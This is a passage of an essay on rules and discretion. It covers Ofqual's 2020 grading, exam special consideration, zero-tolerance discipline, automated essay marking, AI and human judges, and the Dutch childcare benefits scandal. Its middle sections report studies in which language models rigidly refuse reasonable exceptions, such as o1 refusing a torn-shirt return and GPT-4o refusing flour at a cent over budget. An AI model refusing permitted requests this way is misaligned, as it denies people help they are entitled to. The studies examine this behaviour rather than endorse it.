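*Exams 2020* (Whittaker, 2020) describes the appeals that Ofqual offered shortly before results day. Pupils could not appeal themselves. A school could appeal if there was a mistake in the data, or if its past pupils were a poor guide to its current ones, for instance because of a fire or because a boys' school had started admitting girls. It could also appeal on behalf of unusually strong or weak pupils. Pearson, one of the exam boards, asked for statistics about the pupils or objective evidence of disruptive events, and told schools not to send mock exam results. Schools could therefore argue that the model had compared their pupils with the wrong group, but individual pupils had little chance to show what they could do.

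Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The government had just promised a new kind of appeal based on mock exams, but Ofqual doubted it could run these appeals fairly. Ofqual published rules for them on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August, then withdrew the rules that night after the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, objected. The next day Ofqual decided to abandon the calculated grades. Williamson (2020), in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, said the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA summer 2020* (2020) confirmed that pupils would get the higher of their calculated grade and their teachers' grade.

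This removed Priya's problem but brought back the ones the model was designed to solve. Pupils with cautious teachers were again at a disadvantage, and pupils from other years had to compete with people with much higher grades. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades rose most at schools with weaker past results, probably because their pupils had more room to move up. Pupils still could not challenge a teacher's judgement. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals, malpractice, maladministration complaints* (2020) explained that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge what grade a pupil would have got.

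In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor apologised and concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. In Taylor's view, the public will not trust a process that gives people no chance to affect their own result in a fair test. This seems right about trust. A pupil who gets a B after a bad exam has at least had a chance to earn an A, and making an algorithm more accurate does not provide that chance.

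### Marks for illness and bereavement

In a normal year, examiners see only a pupil's written answers, and a pupil whose father died the week before may write worse ones. England's exam boards allow for this through special consideration, under common rules from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents them. The school applies, and the board adds a small percentage of the paper's maximum mark.

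| Marks added | Typical reasons |
|---|---|
| 5% | Terminal illness of the pupil or a parent, or a death in the immediate family within the previous two months |
| 4% | Life-threatening illness, or major surgery close to the exam |
| 3% | Recent death of a close friend, or a recently broken limb |
| 2% | Illness at the time of the exam |
| 1% | Noise in the exam room, or hay fever |

On a paper with 80 marks, the maximum adjustment is four marks. If a grade covers eight marks, that is half a grade, so it helps only pupils who were already fairly close to the next grade. A pupil who misses a paper for a good reason can still receive a grade based on the others, if she has completed enough of the assessment. Long-term disabilities normally come under separate arrangements, such as extra time.

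These allowances are a form of compassion set out in rules, like the early release of dying prisoners. Pupils don't have to persuade an examiner to pity them, and two pupils with the same kind of loss receive the same allowance whichever board they use. But the allowance depends on the type of event, not on how it affected the pupil. A pupil devastated by a close friend's death gets 3%, while one whose parent has died gets 5% even if they hardly knew that parent. Measuring each pupil's grief would be intrusive and unreliable, so the crude scale is probably the better choice.

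The boards' small adjustment is a compromise between two views of what a grade is for. Four marks may be far too few if a grade records what a pupil could have done, but even four are hard to justify if it records what she did. Universities can take any remaining disadvantage into account when they decide whom to admit.

### Zero tolerance in school discipline

American schools tried removing such allowances through zero-tolerance policies, which spread in the 1990s and set fixed, usually severe punishments for certain offences whatever the circumstances. *Are Zero Tolerance Policies Effective in the Schools?* (2008), by a task force of the American Psychological Association, begins with the case of a ten-year-old girl whose mother had put a small knife in her lunchbox to cut an apple. The girl handed it to her teacher at once, but the school expelled her for possessing a weapon. She was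 guilty in the same way as Aristotle's man with the iron ring, under the wording of a rule meant for other people.

The task force found that suspension rates still varied widely between schools under zero tolerance, although supporters had expected the policy to make discipline more consistent. Staff attitudes explained the variation at least as well as pupils' behaviour did. Even when the punishment is fixed, a teacher still has to decide whether a remark was defiant and whether to report it. The task force also found no good evidence that the policies made schools safer. Suspended pupils tended to misbehave more afterwards, although this could be because schools suspend the pupils most likely to misbehave. The task force recommended keeping zero tolerance for the most serious offences and giving teachers more flexibility with the rest.

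Later studies were better at separating cause from effect. F. Chris Curran (2016) compared American states before and after they passed zero-tolerance laws. Suspension rates rose by about half a percentage point, and by more for Black pupils than for white ones, but head teachers did not report consistently better behaviour. In *The School to Prison Pipeline* (2019), Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Stephen Billings and David Deming studied a North Carolina district where redrawn school boundaries had sent similar children to different schools. Children assigned to a school with a suspension rate one standard deviation above average were 15% to 20% more likely to be arrested and jailed as adults. The study measured strictness in general, so it does not show that fixed penalties are worse than frequent suspensions at a head teacher's discretion.

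### Computers that mark essays

Unlike Ofqual's model, a program that marks essays judges what the pupil wrote. *Can AI Grade Your Essays?* (Kathrin Seßler and colleagues, 2025) compared the marks that five language models and 37 teachers gave to 20 essays by German pupils aged about 13. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the teachers, where 1 would mean that both put the essays in the same order. The models agreed with the teachers more closely about language than about content, and tended to give higher marks. Ofqual had found roughly the same strengths and weaknesses in teachers, who were good at ranking but generous with grades. The sample was small, and newer models are much more capable.

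The models' marks were not fully repeatable either. When o1 marked the same essays several times, its consistency was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. An exam board could fix this by averaging several marks for each essay or by keeping the first.

Agreement with human markers is a weak test of how well a program grades unusual answers, because most essays are ordinary. If 20 of 1,000 essays are highly original, a program could be wrong about all 20 and still agree with the markers on 95% of the essays. Programs can also overrate bad essays. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built a program that generated pompous nonsense, and automated markers of the time gave its essays high scores.

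Texas, which began using automated marking widely in its state tests in late 2023, sends about a quarter of the written answers to human markers. These include answers that the program scores with low confidence, such as those containing slang or words in another language. Sending uncertain answers to humans is a sensible safeguard, but it misses those that the program marks wrongly with high confidence, such as a strange but brilliant essay that gets a low mark.

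Someone else must be able to notice when automated marking goes wrong. In 2025, NBC10 Boston reported that a fault in the automated marking of Massachusetts's state tests had given wrong scores to about 1,400 essays. The state found the fault after a primary school teacher in Lowell read her pupils' essays and saw that the scores made no sense. Texas lets families ask for a new mark but charges $50 unless the score goes up, which may deter the families least able to pay. An appeal is also only useful if a person reads the essay afresh.

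## How language models handle rules and exceptions

Language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Some can mark essays, as in the German study, and companies also use them to answer customers and carry out small tasks. Unlike a points form, a language model can process any written fact, including one that the people who wrote the rules didn't anticipate. Researchers can test whether that fact affects the model's decision.

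In an early study, *When to Make Exceptions*, Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2022) asked models to predict when people would let somebody break a rule, such as the rule against cutting in line. The models did little better than chance and often gave the same prediction for every case.

### Flour at a cent over the limit

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) asked models to make such decisions themselves. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a stated policy and a request to depart from it. Each scenario had six versions, differing in how far the request broke the policy or how good the reason for it was. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has told you not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In December 2024, 303 Americans each answered one version of every scenario, so about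 50 people saw each version.

| Request | People who agreed |
|---|---|
| Buy the flour at $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Run a red light on an empty road to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today to a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Take back a shirt that arrived torn, when shirts must be in their original condition | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 10.01 miles, when the limit is 10 | 59.6% |
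| Deliver a pizza 25 miles, when the limit is 10 | 9.4% |

DiSorbo and colleagues put the same requests to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all released by mid-2025. The models usually refused, and the size of the violation made little difference. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

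OpenAI's o1 refused to take back the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition. Aristotle's example of the iron ring illustrates the same mistake. The shop presumably made the policy to stop customers from returning clothes they had worn or damaged, and this customer had done neither.

Strictness is harder to fault in some of the other scenarios. A welfare officer who pays a family above the limit is spending public money without authority, and the family would still get its benefits within 45 days. Participants also had nothing to lose by being generous, whereas a real employee might get into trouble. The format required a yes or no, so nobody could ring the friend to ask about the extra cent, as a sensible assistant might. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid adherence may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

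### Changing the prompt and changing the model

One possible remedy is to tell the model which moral theory to use. DiSorbo and colleagues tried three theories with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but it still refused to buy the flour at $10.01 under each one. Its reason under consequentialism was that overspending might upset the friend. Under duty-based ethics it was the duty to follow the friend's instruction, and under virtue ethics it was integrity. The consequentialist reason is a bad one, since most people would rather spend an extra cent than have no birthday cake.

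Asking a smaller version of GPT-4o to work through the policy and the exception in steps helped only slightly. The average gap between its refusal rates and people's fell from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

Further training worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained copies of two models on people's answers to a single scenario. They trained some copies on the yes-or-no answers alone and others on the answers with people's explanations. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

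| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training GPT-4o on 50 answers with explanations had more effect than training it on 303 answers without them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better without explanations, so these results don't establish that a model has to learn why people make exceptions. The GPT-4o figures also cover only four or five of the ten scenarios, because OpenAI's system rejected the training data for the rest.

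The last row of the table shows a more impressive result. A model trained on exceptions to one policy also became more flexible about policies it had not been trained on. Like people, it refused more often as the violation grew larger, so it had not simply learned to say yes more often. When DiSorbo and colleagues compared the models' rates with people's rates for the wrong versions, the match was always worse.

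But a model can come close to people's refusal rates without having good judgement. About 60% of people would deliver the pizza to the customer 10.01 miles away. A model that approved 60% of such orders at random would match that rate exactly but treat identical customers differently. A model that approved every such order would be about 40 points from the human rate but have no noise. When DiSorbo and colleagues set the randomness of the trained models' output to zero, the models nearly always answered the same question the same way, and they still granted many more exceptions than untrained models. So a company can have flexibility with almost no noise, but where people disagree, someone has to decide which answer the model should give.

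### A war-crimes appeal

The people in that study were not experts, and professionals may follow their rules more closely. Two experiments on US federal judges allow a comparison with people whose job is to apply the law.

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave about 30 judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, which favoured overturning the conviction, while the others received one that did not, which favoured upholding it. The experimenters also told some judges that the general regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and told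 others that he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the same case through GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. They compared the results with those of the judges and 91 law students. The table covers the cases where the precedent favoured upholding the conviction.

| Share upholding the conviction | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
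|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unremorseful defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |

The judges' decisions depended heavily on what kind of man the defendant was, while GPT-4o and the students mostly followed the precedent. The judges' figures are rough because only about eight judges heard each version. GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long for it to read with the other papers.

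Ignoring remorse was probably correct because the appeal concerned the general's guilt. Later regret does not change what he did during the war, though a judge might take it as a sign of what he had intended. At sentencing, judges often have a legal duty to consider remorse. The experiment therefore does not show that GPT-4o would ignore Ruth's repentance if a guideline listed it as a reason for leniency.

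Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. They doubt that training it on published opinions would help, because none of the judges' written reasons mentioned sympathy. A model that learns from what judges write may learn how they justify their decisions but not everything that influences those decisions.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment used a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger was injured while her friend was driving, and she suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap.

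In half of the versions, a Wyoming court hears the case and must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, a South Dakota court hears it and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where the driver and the passenger both lived at the time. In some versions, the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, and in the others the states were swapped. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

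In 52% of cases, the judges applied the law that the experimenters considered correct. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025), which was correct in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro (Google, 2025) did equally well. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on either model.

Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-5 the better judge. South Dakota's standard lists several things to consider, so a judge who chose the law of the place where the accident happened may have used the discretion it allows. Many judges also seem to have disliked Kansas's cap. The judges chose Kansas law in 31% of cases, although it was correct in 46%. They avoided it more under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. In 2019, after the experiment, Kansas's supreme court struck down the cap for interfering with the right to a jury trial. If judges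 never resist a law that seems unjust, the law may improve more slowly.

Dislike of the cap cannot explain all of the judges' departures from the law. In one version, South Dakota's standard pointed to Nebraska law, which would have given a sympathetic passenger her full damages. Nearly half of the judges who heard it chose Kansas law instead, which cut her damages by $500,000. Few judges heard each version, but this choice is hard to explain as an attempt to do justice. Posner and Saran also found that some judges were wrong about where the passenger lived.

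Older models did less well. GPT-4.1, from 2025, was right half the time, in every South Dakota case and no Wyoming case. Its answers were perfectly repeatable, but it never applied Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always used the law of the state where the two people lived.

Models also seem to be more consistent than judges in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence, and found much less variation among the models' sentences. It measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which is not necessarily just. The audit of federal judges has the same weakness.

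### The same dilemma in different words

Models can be much less consistent when nobody gives them a rule. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three models to reason as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist. They wrote three versions of the question for each dilemma, changing the framing slightly but not the situation. They then used software and human checking to translate the answers into logical statements, which they compared in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the dilemma and the ethical theory.

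The translation works roughly as follows. Let *t* stand for telling a patient the truth, O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permissible that". Then

O(*t*) = ¬P(¬*t*),

where ¬ means "not". If telling the truth is obligatory, withholding it is not permissible. A model that gives O(*t*) in one answer and P(¬*t*) in another has therefore contradicted itself.

This method is precise, but it can be too strict. Someone who says that doctors must tell patients the truth, and later says that doctors may wait until a patient is out of surgery, has probably added an exception they left out before. The reworded questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, which may justify different answers. With three answers per dilemma there are only three pairs, so one odd answer can raise the rate from 0% to 67%.

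The three models were also small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so the results are weak evidence about the largest models. They were a Mistral model from 2023, a Llama model from 2024 and an open OpenAI model from 2025. Some larger models have given inconsistent answers even to exactly the same question. Posner and Saran cite a test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all from 2024, decided invented legal disputes. Some of them were inconsistent in this way in up to half of the cases, even with the randomness setting at zero.

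In an experiment that Nokhiz and colleagues describe, ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. The advice shifted users' own moral judgements, and users underestimated its influence.

### Rigid about policies, unstable about principles

Language models will not exceed a spending limit by even a cent, but their judgements about honesty change. One explanation is that a stated policy requires less interpretation than a moral principle. A model can apply "Do not pay more than $10" by comparing two numbers, and developers train models to follow instructions. To apply "Act as a virtuous person would", the model has to work out which considerations matter, and the wording of the question can make some more prominent than others.

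GPT-4o's answers about the flour fit this explanation. The limit determined the decision, and the moral theory changed only the reasons given for it. The dilemmas had no limit, so the framing had more influence. This is the difference between a rule and a standard. People also respond differently to the two, although they are more willing than GPT-4o to set aside a rule when it gives a bad result.

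The explanation is still a guess, because the two studies used different models and questions. Researchers could test it by adding a written policy to the reworded dilemmas. If the explanation is right, the contradictions should mostly disappear, and the models should start refusing reasonable exceptions. GPT-5's perfect record under South Dakota's standard suggests that a capable model can be consistent without a strict rule, though the case papers included two precedents that pointed to the answer. None of these experiments included a model released in 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

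### What developers ask of their models

How strictly a model follows a policy depends partly on what its developer wants. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and which the company uses to train them. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for users to talk a model out of. But it argues that rules fail in unforeseen situations, and that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where it does no good may give the model a worse understanding of its purpose. Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic, such as a ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

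OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, focuses more on who has authority over the model. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from the business that builds a product with the model, and then those from the user. Some rules bind everybody, while others are defaults that businesses or users can change. The document includes many worked examples of good and bad answers. In the first version, OpenAI explained that fixed rules suit high-stakes situations but are unsuitable for many other conflicts.

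The two companies therefore disagree less than the styles of their documents suggest. Both use fixed rules where errors would be disastrous and leave most other cases to judgement. Both want models to respect a business's reasonable policies, so a model that enforces a shop's returns policy is partly doing what its developer intended. But Anthropic tells Claude to consider what a business would most plausibly want when its instructions do not cover a situation, and OpenAI asks its models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. This is close to Aristotle's advice to decide as the lawmaker would if present. By that standard, refusing the return of the torn shirt was a failure, because few shops would want to keep a customer's money for a shirt they had sent out damaged.

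Training models on one scenario changed how they handled nine others, so what models learn about a policy in one situation can affect their behavior in others. This is relevant to Anthropic's worry about narrow rules, because if flexibility can generalize in this way, rigidity may too.

### Learning from precedents

Written principles leave a model to work out what they mean in each case. K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed adding a collection of decided cases, much as courts use precedents. Their process has four steps:

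1. Collect questions that people might ask a model in some field, such as law or medicine.
2. Ask experts which features of those questions should affect the answer.
3. Use a language model to vary these features and produce new cases.
4. Ask members of the public to judge the cases and improve them.

A model could then look up the most similar cases before it answers. This would help with the torn shirt, because a shop could record one decision about damaged deliveries instead of trying to list every exception in its policy. It would also let people who disagree about principles agree on particular cases.

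The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar, which is Hart's varying criterion again. Software often finds similar texts by comparing their words. Files about a thief who cares for her father and a thief who stole from the father she cares for would share most of their words, but the care counts in favour of the first thief and against the second. The experts' list of features is meant to prevent such mistakes, but it covers only the features they thought of. A model that follows precedents closely will also repeat any bad ones until somebody removes them.

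### Whether the process matters

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2019 that if a model's decisions and opinions were as good as a competent judge's, courts should be willing to use it, however it reaches its answers. He proposed a contest in which a model and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and experts assess them without knowing who wrote which. The model passes if its opinions are at least as persuasive as the average judge's. Volokh chose persuasion because hard legal questions have no answer key, and because we assess human judges in much the same way, without access to their thoughts.

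GPT-4.1 shows why good outputs may not be enough. Anyone who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found it perfect, with no warning that it would get every Wyoming case wrong. Knowing how a system reaches its answers helps to predict what it will do in cases the test left out. Volokh could answer that the examiners should have used more cases, but no test can include every future case.

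Persuasive reasons are also weak evidence of a good decision if a model can write them for any result. GPT-4o, for example, defended the same refusal under three moral theories. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The same is true of people. The judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. Insincerity is therefore a reason to distrust written opinions in general, whether a person or a program wrote them.

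Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they could accurately predict what a good judge would decide, because their predictions would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. On this view, a program might spare Ruth because her file resembles others that ended in leniency, rather than because her father needs her.

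Researchers can partly test for this. They could change the fact while keeping the wording as similar as possible, for instance by making the father healthy, and then change the wording while keeping the fact. If the decision changes with the fact but not with the wording, the correlation is at least with the right reason. This would not satisfy someone who thinks a judge must understand the reason as well as respond to it, though courts rarely have better evidence about a human judge.

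Tasioulas's objection would still apply if a model passed every such test. He argues that the rule of law depends on how courts reach decisions as well as what they decide, and he stresses explanation, answerability and reciprocity. A judge who sends Ruth to prison can explain the decision to her, is responsible for it, and lives under the same law. Tasioulas concludes that replacing judges with machines has drawbacks that a comparison of outputs leaves out, but not that it should never be done.

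Those drawbacks are less serious when people choose to accept them. The American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside the courts, has developed an AI system to do this, and two companies might reasonably prefer a quick, cheap decision to one made by a person who can answer for it. A defendant like Ruth has no such choice, and she has much more to lose.

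## Designing a system that can make exceptions

People can apply rules as rigidly as any program, without making exceptions. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often over small errors. Its officials came to believe the law allowed no leniency.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands introduced its childcare allowance in 2005. The state paid part of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents had to pay the rest. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the tax authority sometimes checked a claim up to five years after granting it. If it found an error, such as a missing signature or a contribution the parent had not fully paid, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year.

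Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000. The allowance covered €10,000, and the parent paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, so about 96% of the bill was paid. A proportionate rule would let the parent keep that share of the allowance and repay about €417, but the all-or-nothing rule required repayment of the full €10,000. Poorer parents received larger allowances, so they generally faced larger repayment demands.

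The authority also refused personal repayment plans to parents it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence, a label it gave to 25,000 to 35,000 people. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) from the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, reports that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents the reason.

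In 2004, the Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills and is the country's highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, in effect because an agency that paid so many benefits had to process them mechanically.

Even without the clause, the law did not explicitly require full repayment. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised the tax authority that it could set a lower allowance and assess each case individually, and called the stricter reading only "arguable". The authority chose the stricter reading, and the Council of State upheld it. In 2012 a minister wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions, but after another such ruling his officials told him he had no legal alternative.

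On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position. Under the statute, parents still owed "the entire amount of the recovery", but the court now held that the authority could set that amount and had to weigh the consequences for the parent. On this reading, the statute had always allowed leniency. The court later apologised for keeping to its strict interpretation for too long, as DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) reports.

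### The repayment rule and the risk model

The tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of inaccuracy, and officials then checked the applications it selected. The model did not set the repayments, though the affair is often remembered as a scandal about an algorithm. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory.

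An invented example with 1,000 Dutch parents and 1,000 parents of other nationalities shows the two harms separately. In each group, 100 parents have made the €500 mistake described above. The authority checks 5% of the Dutch parents and 15% of the others, so it finds about 5 mistakes in the first group and 15 in the second. Without nationality in the model, it would check 10% of each group.

| Policy | Dutch parents repay | Other parents repay |
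|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, with nationality in the model | €50,000 | €150,000 |
| All or nothing, without nationality | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Proportionate, with nationality | €2,100 | €6,300 |
| Proportionate, without nationality | €4,200 | €4,200 |

Removing nationality from the model ends the inequality but leaves the total at €200,000. Changing the repayment rule cuts the total by about 96%, but parents of other nationalities still pay three times as much, so the Netherlands needed both reforms. The example leaves out the harm of the checks themselves, which could delay payments to parents who had done nothing wrong.

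An anti-fraud team, not the model, selected some of the families. The team investigated childcare organisations and stopped payments to whole groups of their customers, on the untested assumption that 80% of those customers were in the wrong. In the best-known case, which affected 232 families, investigators eventually found no fraud.

### Later changes to Dutch law

The cabinet introduced proportionate repayments in December 2019. A law of July 2020 widened the hardship clause, which had covered only the effects of an asset test. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

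A further bill covers social security more generally. DutchNews.nl's *Van Hijum proposes law ending sanctions for "honest mistakes"* (2025) reports that, under the minister's proposal, agencies could give more warnings before imposing penalties and would have five years to reclaim overpayments instead of 20. It also gives an estimate of €14 billion for compensation in the childcare affair. Janos (2026), in *Quote du jour*, quotes a description of the bill's "right to make a mistake", which is meant to stop a single error from causing spiralling debt. Councils would also consider how serious the breach was, how far the person was to blame, and whether the council itself had contributed to the problem. The lower house passed the bill on 2 July 2026, and BILL's tracking page, *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, lists it as under consideration in the Senate.

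Reform of general administrative law has been slower. In October 2026, members of parliament were still asking when they would learn the final content of a bill to strengthen its safeguards (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden over stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking*, 2026).

### Six places for judgement

The designers of a decision system can make room for judgement at several points, from the choice of objective to the final appeal.

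| Where judgement enters | What it catches | What it misses | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of objective | Foreseeable harm to many people | Rare facts about one person | Presenting a political choice as a technical one |
| Exceptions written as rules | Common, recognised hardships | Circumstances nobody listed | Arranging the facts to fit a category |
| Referral of unusual cases | Records that look odd or uncertain | Confident mistakes | Treating unusual people as suspects |
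| Overrides with reasons | Facts that an official notices | Cases where the official doesn't look or fears blame | Favouritism behind a stock phrase |
| Hardship clauses | Ruinous results of a correctly applied rule | People who don't know they can ask | Never using the clause, or using it for friends |
| Appeal panels | Mistakes that a fresh reader can see | People who give up or cannot wait | Delaying until people give up |

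A system's objective affects the most people and is usually the hardest part to challenge. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks on benefits, on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing incorrect awards. This gave managers a reason to find errors and no comparable reason to avoid false accusations. An objective that also counted wrongful demands would have helped thousands of families, but parents could not have appealed against the business plan that set it.

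Written exceptions treat people in the same situation alike. English exam boards, for example, add fixed marks for illness or bereavement. But written exceptions work badly if the list of them is too short. The original Dutch hardship clause might have helped somebody with an unusual asset, but it did not help a parent who had forgotten a signature.

Referring a case to an official makes exceptions possible only if the official has the time and authority to decide in favour of the person affected. The Dutch risk model referred unusual applications to officials who were looking for reasons to refuse them. In Denmark, an algorithm picks out people who may have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90% of the cases opened because of it did not involve fraud. A high rate of false alarms may be acceptable if a check means a short phone call,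 but not if it means stopping someone's income. In Rotterdam, people flagged by a risk score could lose their benefits over small errors, according to Lighthouse Reports.

An override lets an official act on a fact at once, before the decision has done any damage. A hardship clause goes further by letting an official reject the result of a rule even when all the facts are correct. The Dutch Council for the Judiciary warned that one such clause might lead to frequent appeals. Hardship clauses also depend on people being willing to use them. Dutch administrative law already contained a general ban on disproportionate decisions, but until 2019 the Council of State held that it did not apply to decisions to reclaim childcare allowance.

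An appeal panel can correct officials who refuse to use their powers, but a panel that misreads the law in the same way as those officials will confirm their mistake. The UK's National Appeals Panel, for example, lets some patients join the liver waiting list even though they do not meet the usual criteria. The Dutch authority was slow to handle objections, and its reviews were not independent of the official who had made the first decision. Some parents later won in the lower courts, but the authority appealed and the Council of State overturned those decisions.

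### When overrides are worth allowing

Call an override warranted if it leads to a better result than the system's recommendation. Let *p* be the share of overrides that are warranted. Each warranted one gains *G*, each unwarranted one loses *L*, and each costs *c* to review. The average value of an override is then

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*.

This is positive when

*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*).

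Suppose a warranted override gains 4 (*G*), a mistaken one loses 1 (*L*), and reviewing each override takes away 0.5 (*c*). The share of overrides that are warranted (*p*) must then be above 1.5/5, or 0.3, for the institution to benefit. At exactly 0.3, 30 of every 100 overrides are warranted and gain 120 in total. The other 70 lose 70, and reviewing all 100 takes away another 50, so the institution breaks even. Allowing overrides can therefore be worthwhile even if most of them are mistakes, provided that the warranted ones do enough good.

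Officials also have to read the requests they refuse, so the burden of review is easy to underestimate. If they read five requests for each one they grant, the burden per override is 2.5 and the threshold rises to 0.7. Overrides also become less reliable if people learn which stories get requests granted, so the reliability measured in a trial may not last.

An average can hide large differences between officials. If half of the overrides come from officials who are right 50% of the time and half from officials who are right 10% of the time, the average is 30% and the policy seems pointless, even though the first group's overrides are worthwhile. Bail judges differed in this way, and a court would have struggled to identify the better ones reliably. It may be easier to identify the kinds of reason that are usually good and allow overrides only for those.

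The formula also leaves out warranted requests that officials refuse. An agency that grants only the ten most obvious requests a year may have a *p* of 1 while turning away hundreds of people with good claims. The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A lenient benefits decision may cost each taxpayer almost nothing, but an exception for one transplant patient can deprive another of a liver.

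The gain, *G*, is hardest to measure when the reason for an override is mercy, because no later event can show how much sparing Ruth was worth. Almost any act of mercy can pass the test if the judge in her case sets *G*, but none will if the company that sells the software sets it or if everyone leaves it at zero.

Rearranging the formula makes the choice easier to discuss. Overrides pay when

*G* > ((1 − *p*)*L* + *c*) / *p*.

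If the other values stay the same, *G* must be above 4 when 30% of the merciful decisions are warranted, and above 14 when only 10% are. A legislature could then debate whether the benefit of sparing one person who should receive mercy is more than 14 times the harm of sparing one who should not. That is still a moral judgement, and it should be made by people who answer to the public for it. The test also cannot be used to determine whether someone has a right to be heard. If Ruth has a right to present her case, a court must not refuse to hear it on the grounds that most such cases fail.

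### Keeping exceptions consistent

Other people can check whether an exception is consistent only if they know the reason for it. A reason such as "exceptional circumstances" is too vague to be useful. A good record would include the fact that mattered, why the rule gave the wrong result, and how far the official departed from the rule. Agencies can publish these reasons without naming the people involved.

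Publishing decisions also helps reveal problems with the rule. In 2019 the Council of State said that the number of similar cases over the years had made the harm apparent. Somebody who could search all the parents' cases might have seen the pattern years earlier. The Venice Commission heard that the Netherlands published only about 5% of its court judgments, and it suggested using software to make anonymous publication easier. It also wanted judges to have a way to warn parliament when a law kept causing problems.

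Later officials can use published exceptions as precedents. They should follow an earlier exception or explain what is different about the new case. If the same reason for an exception comes up often, the agency should write it into the rules. But precedent can also make an agency consistently harsh. The Dutch tax authority sought court rulings that confirmed its approach, which made leniency harder. An agency should therefore review its precedents regularly, including the ones that favour it.

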